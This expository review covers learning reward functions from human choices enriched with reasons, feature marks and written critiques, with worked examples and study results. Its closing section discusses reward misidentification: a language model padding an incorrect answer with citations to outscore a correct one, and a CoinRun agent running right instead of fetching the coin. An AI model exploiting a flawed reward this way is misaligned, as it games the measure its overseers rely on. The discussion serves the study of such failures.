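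### One choice, several explanations

The simplest reward function has the same form as the score of a linear classifier:

R(A) = θ₁φ₁(A) + θ₂φ₂(A) + … + θ_d φ_d(A)

Here φ₁(A) to φ_d(A) are the features of option A, such as a car's speed, and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights that the learner has to find. The learner cannot observe R directly, so it needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

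P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [ exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ]

If the two rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 2, that option's chance rises to 88%. Only the difference in reward matters, so finding the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, one box is large and red and the other is small and blue, and the person always prefers the large red one. Suppose "large" and "red" are features with values of 1 or 0. The predicted choice then depends only on the sum of their weights, so very different weights fit equally well:

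| Weight of "large" | Weight of "red" | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between these rows. A penalty on large weights would favor the middle row, much as the SVM gave "puck" and "yesterday" equal weights.

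The ambiguity disappears if the person adds "because it is larger". Like a relevance mark, this explanation identifies a feature but not which direction is better, but the person's choice shows the direction.

### Asking drivers for a reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, worked out how to learn from such answers. After each choice, their program asks which feature was most responsible for it. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

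P(person names f) = exp(β |θ_f Δ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β |θ_i Δ_i|)

Δ_f is the difference between the two options in feature f, and β measures how reliably people answer. (The article first prints this formula with only Δ_f inside the absolute value, which would make people unlikely to name anything they dislike. A later formula has the whole product inside.)

For the boxes, with β = 1, the person has an 88%, 50% or 12% chance of naming size for the three rows of the table. If all three rows were equally likely beforehand, the answer "size" changes their probabilities to 59%, 33% and 8%. The predicted chance that the person prefers a large blue box to a small red one rises from 50% to 69%.

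Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving styles, using seven features that included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. In simulations with 20 different true rewards and up to 40 queries, asking for reasons led to more accurate learned rewards than asking for choices alone. When the simulated reasons were completely random, performance fell to about the level of choices alone. They did not simulate people who consistently name the wrong feature.

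They also recruited ten students with driving experience. Each answered 20 queries with reasons and 20 without, and the program learned one reward from each set. The students then watched pairs of simulated drives in ten new situations, with one drive optimal for each reward. They preferred the drive for the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. This is a gain per query, but each query with a reason involved two questions, and the study does not report whether there was also a gain per minute.

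The reasons themselves may not account for all of the improvement. In a pilot study, people seemed to choose more consistently when the program also asked for reasons. When two drives differed by 0.5 in reward, they would pick the better one an estimated 94% of the time, compared with 69% without reasons. This may be because thinking about reasons helps people choose, or because the program tried to make the reasons more informative by selecting pairs that differed in only a few features, which were easier to compare.

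### Using what people leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from the features a person does not mention. If someone prefers the large red box to the small blue one and mentions only size, the method assumes that color did not matter. It swaps the colors and adds a training example in which the person prefers the large blue box to the small red one. Only the first row of the table fits both examples well.

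When several features go unmentioned, the method makes every possible combination of swaps. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, a single choice yields 31 extra examples. Across all 32 examples, the chosen mushroom has each of the two values of an unmentioned feature equally often, so training pushes that feature's weight toward zero. If the person forgot to mention a feature that mattered, all the extra examples reinforce the omission. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that occur in the pair, instead of treating the feature as irrelevant everywhere.

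Their full method also asks which option is better on individual features, such as which mushroom has the better color. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, one for the overall choices and one for the choices about features. In simulations, the full method needed fewer comparisons than learning from overall choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. It also did better with real people's written descriptions of flight preferences, after GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

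For their user study, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and assigned 12 to each kind of query. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared their features, and a third did both and also described the important features in words. Everyone answered 30 queries. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

The researchers gave participants reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore tested whether people can communicate a reward they already know, rather than their own tastes.

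Comparing features took significantly longer than only choosing, but the group that also wrote descriptions was not significantly slower than the choice-only group, even though it had the most to do. With 12 people per group, differences between participants could easily hide the extra time, so the study is weak evidence that writing descriptions takes no extra time.

### When the colors change

Hwang and colleagues tested the box problem in a robot simulator, with cubes instead of boxes. They trained each reward model on pairs in which the larger cube always had the same color for a given task, then swapped the colors. Their method accepts reasons in ordinary language. A language model converts "the cube is larger" into a vector, and the program splits its representation of the robot's behavior into a part along that vector and a part at right angles to it. They train the model so that the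 first part explains the choice and the other part gives both options about the same reward.

For picking up the larger cube, a model trained on choices alone from two tasks ranked 60% of the color-swapped pairs correctly, while the new method reached 82%. A simpler way of adding the reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues, reached only 62%, so a correct reason helps little if the training method still allows color to explain the choice. With twice as many comparisons, the new method improved to 91%, while the others improved only slightly. It also reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. On one of four tasks, however, the new method did slightly worse than training on choices alone.

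A program attached the correct reason to every comparison, much as a feature oracle would, and no people took part. The results resemble those for highlights on shifted data, where feedback about the right evidence helped most after a shortcut stopped working.

### A guarantee for recommendations

Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak (2019), in *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback*, proved how much relevance marks can help a system that learns while it acts. In a *linear bandit* problem, the system repeatedly chooses an item, such as a news article, and receives a rating equal to a linear function of the item's features plus random noise. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best available item every time. To keep regret low, the system must try unfamiliar items without wasting too many recommendations on them.

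Standard methods have regret that grows like d√T, where d is the number of features and T the number of recommendations. If only k features affect the reward, methods designed for this case can achieve √(dkT). When users also mark relevant words, Oswal and colleagues prove a bound that grows like

k√T + 1/p²

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need to know k or which features matter. For 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, and 10,000 recommendations, the three growth terms are 100,000, about 22,400 and 5,000 (leaving out 1/p²). The theorem has large constants, so these numbers compare rates of growth and do not predict actual regret.

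The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The reward is linear and has a nonzero weight on only k features.
- When the system shows a random item, the user marks any given relevant feature with probability at least p.
- Users mark no irrelevant features. If they mark a fixed set of k′ irrelevant ones, the main term becomes (k + k′)√T.

The algorithm shows random items until the user marks a feature. After that, at step t, it shows a random item with probability 1/√t. Otherwise it considers only the marked features, keeps a range of weights that fit the ratings so far, and chooses the item with the highest reward under any of those weights. Each new mark adds a feature to the ones it considers.

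The 1/p² term comes from the random items. After T steps, the system has shown about 2√T of them. It takes about 1/p random items for the user to mark a particular feature, so T has to reach roughly 1/p² before the system can expect to know all the relevant features. Until then, the proof assumes the worst possible regret.

The guarantee fails if users never mark a particular feature, because the algorithm ignores unmarked features. Raghavan and colleagues' scaling method is safer in this respect because it keeps unmarked words.

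On simulated items with 40 features, the algorithm did much better than the standard one when five features were relevant, and about as well when all 40 were. Oswal and colleagues also tested it on newsgroup messages, using the words that annotators had marked for Poulis and Dasgupta, and it again had lower regret. It could run with all 47,781 word features, whereas the standard method would have needed a table with more than two billion entries.

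This study is the closest link between labeled words and rewards, but its participants never rated anything. They marked words for newsgroup topics, and the program computed the ratings from topic labels or from similarity to a chosen message. The theory covers numerical ratings but not choices between two options.

### Reasons for judging a language model's answers

Developers commonly train a language model by having people choose between two answers, fitting a *reward model* to the choices, and then training the language model to score well on it. People could mark the passages or attributes that decided each choice, but programs now do much of this work. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a move from human labels on individual words to labels that a language model generates. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a reward model wrote critiques and marked passages, and people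 only checked its output, judging 94% correct for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used people's written critiques to train a reward model that critiques two answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards such a model only for choosing the answer people preferred, which it can do half the time by guessing. In their tests, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those by a smaller model trained for the task. They therefore added a further reward for a correct choice if the critique made roughly the same main points as the human one. Few comparisons have human critiques, so they trained another model to predict this additional reward for the rest.

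Removing the additional reward lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 63.4 to 61.6. (The article prints 64.8 for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4.)

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no such gain when they repeated the method with other models. Their own method turns each human critique into a list of key points, trains a model to write such lists for new comparisons, and rewards critiques that cover the points correctly. They had human critiques for 12,000 comparisons and only choices for another 48,000. The table compares the training methods. Its last two columns show how a language model trained with each Gemma-based reward model scored on following instructions (IFEval) and on difficult requests (Arena-Hard).

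| What training rewarded | Qwen3-4B reward model, seven benchmarks | Gemma3-12B reward model, seven benchmarks | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training of the language model | – | – | 84.8 | 15.2 |
| Correct choices | 65.9 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 19.2 |
| Choices and similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 19.7 |
| Choices and key points | 69.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 21.4 |

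The human critiques helped only after a model had extended them to other comparisons. When Li and colleagues used the key points to train the reward model only on the 12,000 comparisons with critiques, its average score with Gemma was 67.4, the same as with choices alone. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that rewarding critiques on only part of the data was worse than not rewarding them at all.

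A more capable model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the key points from the human critiques, so it may account for some of the improvement. But performance rose with the number of human critiques, which suggests the critiques contributed too.

The best recent evidence on passages that people mark themselves comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), although it trained the language model directly, without a reward model. Four annotators chose between long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. This took only 9% longer than just choosing, because most of the time went into reading. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time and was trained to rank each new version above the previous one.

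Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts. On the Elo scale, used to rank chess players, the model trained on rewrites scored 1634 and the one trained on choices scored 1465, a difference that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The result supports the whole procedure of marking and rewriting, but it does not isolate the value of the marks, because the study never had the model rewrite its answers without them.

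### No true labels

Researchers can check a labeled word such as "puck" against thousands of messages whose newsgroups are known. Basu and colleagues point out that a real person's reward is internal, so they had participants compare the resulting driving behavior instead. Peng and colleagues could check answers only because they had assigned the rewards themselves. Neither study measured whether people correctly identify the causes of their own preferences. The error rates for judgments about words therefore apply only by analogy to people's judgments about why they prefer something.

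Disagreement is also harder to interpret. Annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. Two people who disagree about whether "goalie" indicates hockey can check the data, but if one person dislikes a passage because it is too long and another likes the detail, both may be right, and a vote would discard the minority's preference.

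Developers can still hold back some choices and test whether the reward model predicts them. But a model can predict the right choice for the wrong reason, as Wang and colleagues found, so accuracy on similar comparisons doesn't show that it relies on the right features. Classifiers have this problem too, as the hockey fan "Dave" illustrates. Some classification tasks, such as filtering unwanted YouTube comments, also depend on personal judgment. The lack of true labels is therefore a matter of degree, though it affects nearly every reward people would want a system to learn.

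### The same feature in different contexts

A labeled word keeps its class wherever it occurs, which is a problem for ambiguous words like "bank". In a reward function, a feature's importance can change even when its meaning does not. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off. A linear reward with one fixed weight for distance must be wrong in at least one of these cases.

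A developer could add a feature that multiplies heat by distance, but 100 features already form 4,950 such pairs. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead ask about one feature at a time. A person compares two situations and says whether the robot respects the distance from the stove better in one of them or equally in both. From these answers, the program learns to adjust the feature's value to the situation before the reward function uses it.

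In a test of this approach, 12 people answered 100 queries about each of two features. Participants rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings leveled off after about 50 queries. Preferences differed between people. For the distance between a sharp utensil and a person, six participants wanted roughly the same behavior, and the other six described five variations.

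The study therefore provides direct evidence that a feature's importance depends on context, and that people can teach a robot how it does. It does not show that people reverse their preferences. A safety warning might improve an answer about cleaning products and spoil one about boiling an egg, but this example extends the argument beyond what the kitchen study found.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) handles context by having annotators write a criterion for each pair of answers and then choose the better answer by that criterion, so the same pair can have different winners under different criteria. The annotators were the paper's own authors, so the study is a weak test of whether ordinary users could do this.

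### Features the learner does not have

Telling a robot that size matters cannot help if the robot represents only color. Text classifiers have a mild form of this problem when people suggest a phrase outside the vocabulary, such as "space shuttle", but a program can add the phrase just by counting how often it appears. Features such as "condescending" or "drives nervously" are much harder to add, because someone first has to build a way to measure them.

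A fixed list of features can also lead an honest person to give a wrong answer. The seven driving features of Basu and colleagues do not include hard braking, so a passenger who dislikes a drive for that reason would have to choose another feature, perhaps speed, or skip the question. Letting people answer "I don't know" improved the results in simulation, but a skipped question doesn't show which feature is missing. Basu and colleagues, as well as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, acknowledge that their methods require features that people can understand.

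Research on explaining reward models has found the same limit. According to *RewardExplainer* (2026), methods that test a fixed set of attributes, such as clarity and correctness, can miss more specific behavior that affects a model's scores. This concerns what a trained reward model has learned, so it is only indirect evidence about the reasons people would give.

People who give reasons in ordinary language do not have to choose from a fixed list of features. Hwang and colleagues' method can accept any sentence, and so can reward models that write critiques. However, the system still has to connect the words to something it can detect in the robot's behavior or the answer. Hwang and colleagues tested their method with reasons that matched the simulator's features, such as size, so their results do not show what happens when a person names a new feature.

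### Optimizing a mistake

A classifier that wrongly relies on "Dave" makes mistakes only on the messages it happens to receive, whereas a *policy*, the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions, can favor actions that lead to whatever the reward function overvalues.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 1 point for being correct and 0.2 points for each citation, although people don't care about citations. If existing answers have at most two citations, a correct answer always beats an incorrect one, so a test on these answers would find no error. But a language model trained on this reward could write an incorrect answer with ten citations and score 2 points, twice as much as a correct answer without any.

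*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which policies trained on a mistaken reward moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features and errors in people's choices made the problem worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

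In the theorem by Oswal and colleagues, wrongly marking k′ irrelevant features only slows learning. Their system receives a new rating after every recommendation, which can correct the weight on a marked word that is worthless. This tolerance for wrong marks doesn't carry over to training a policy on a fixed reward model, where nothing corrects the weight on citations.

Several experiments optimized a reward that used people's reasons. The students in the driving study preferred drives that were optimal for such a reward, though the study used a simple simulator with only seven features. Wang and colleagues trained a language model for 100 steps with their reward model. Four other language models preferred its answers 52% of the time, and those from training on choices alone 39% of the time. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result. In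 Li and colleagues' test, training with a choice-only reward model slightly reduced the instruction-following score, while training with key points increased it.

These results suggest that good reasons can make a reward safer to optimize, but none of the experiments tested what happens when people give bad ones. To find out, researchers could replace a known share of people's reasons with plausible wrong ones, train a policy on each version, and have the same people judge each policy's behavior.
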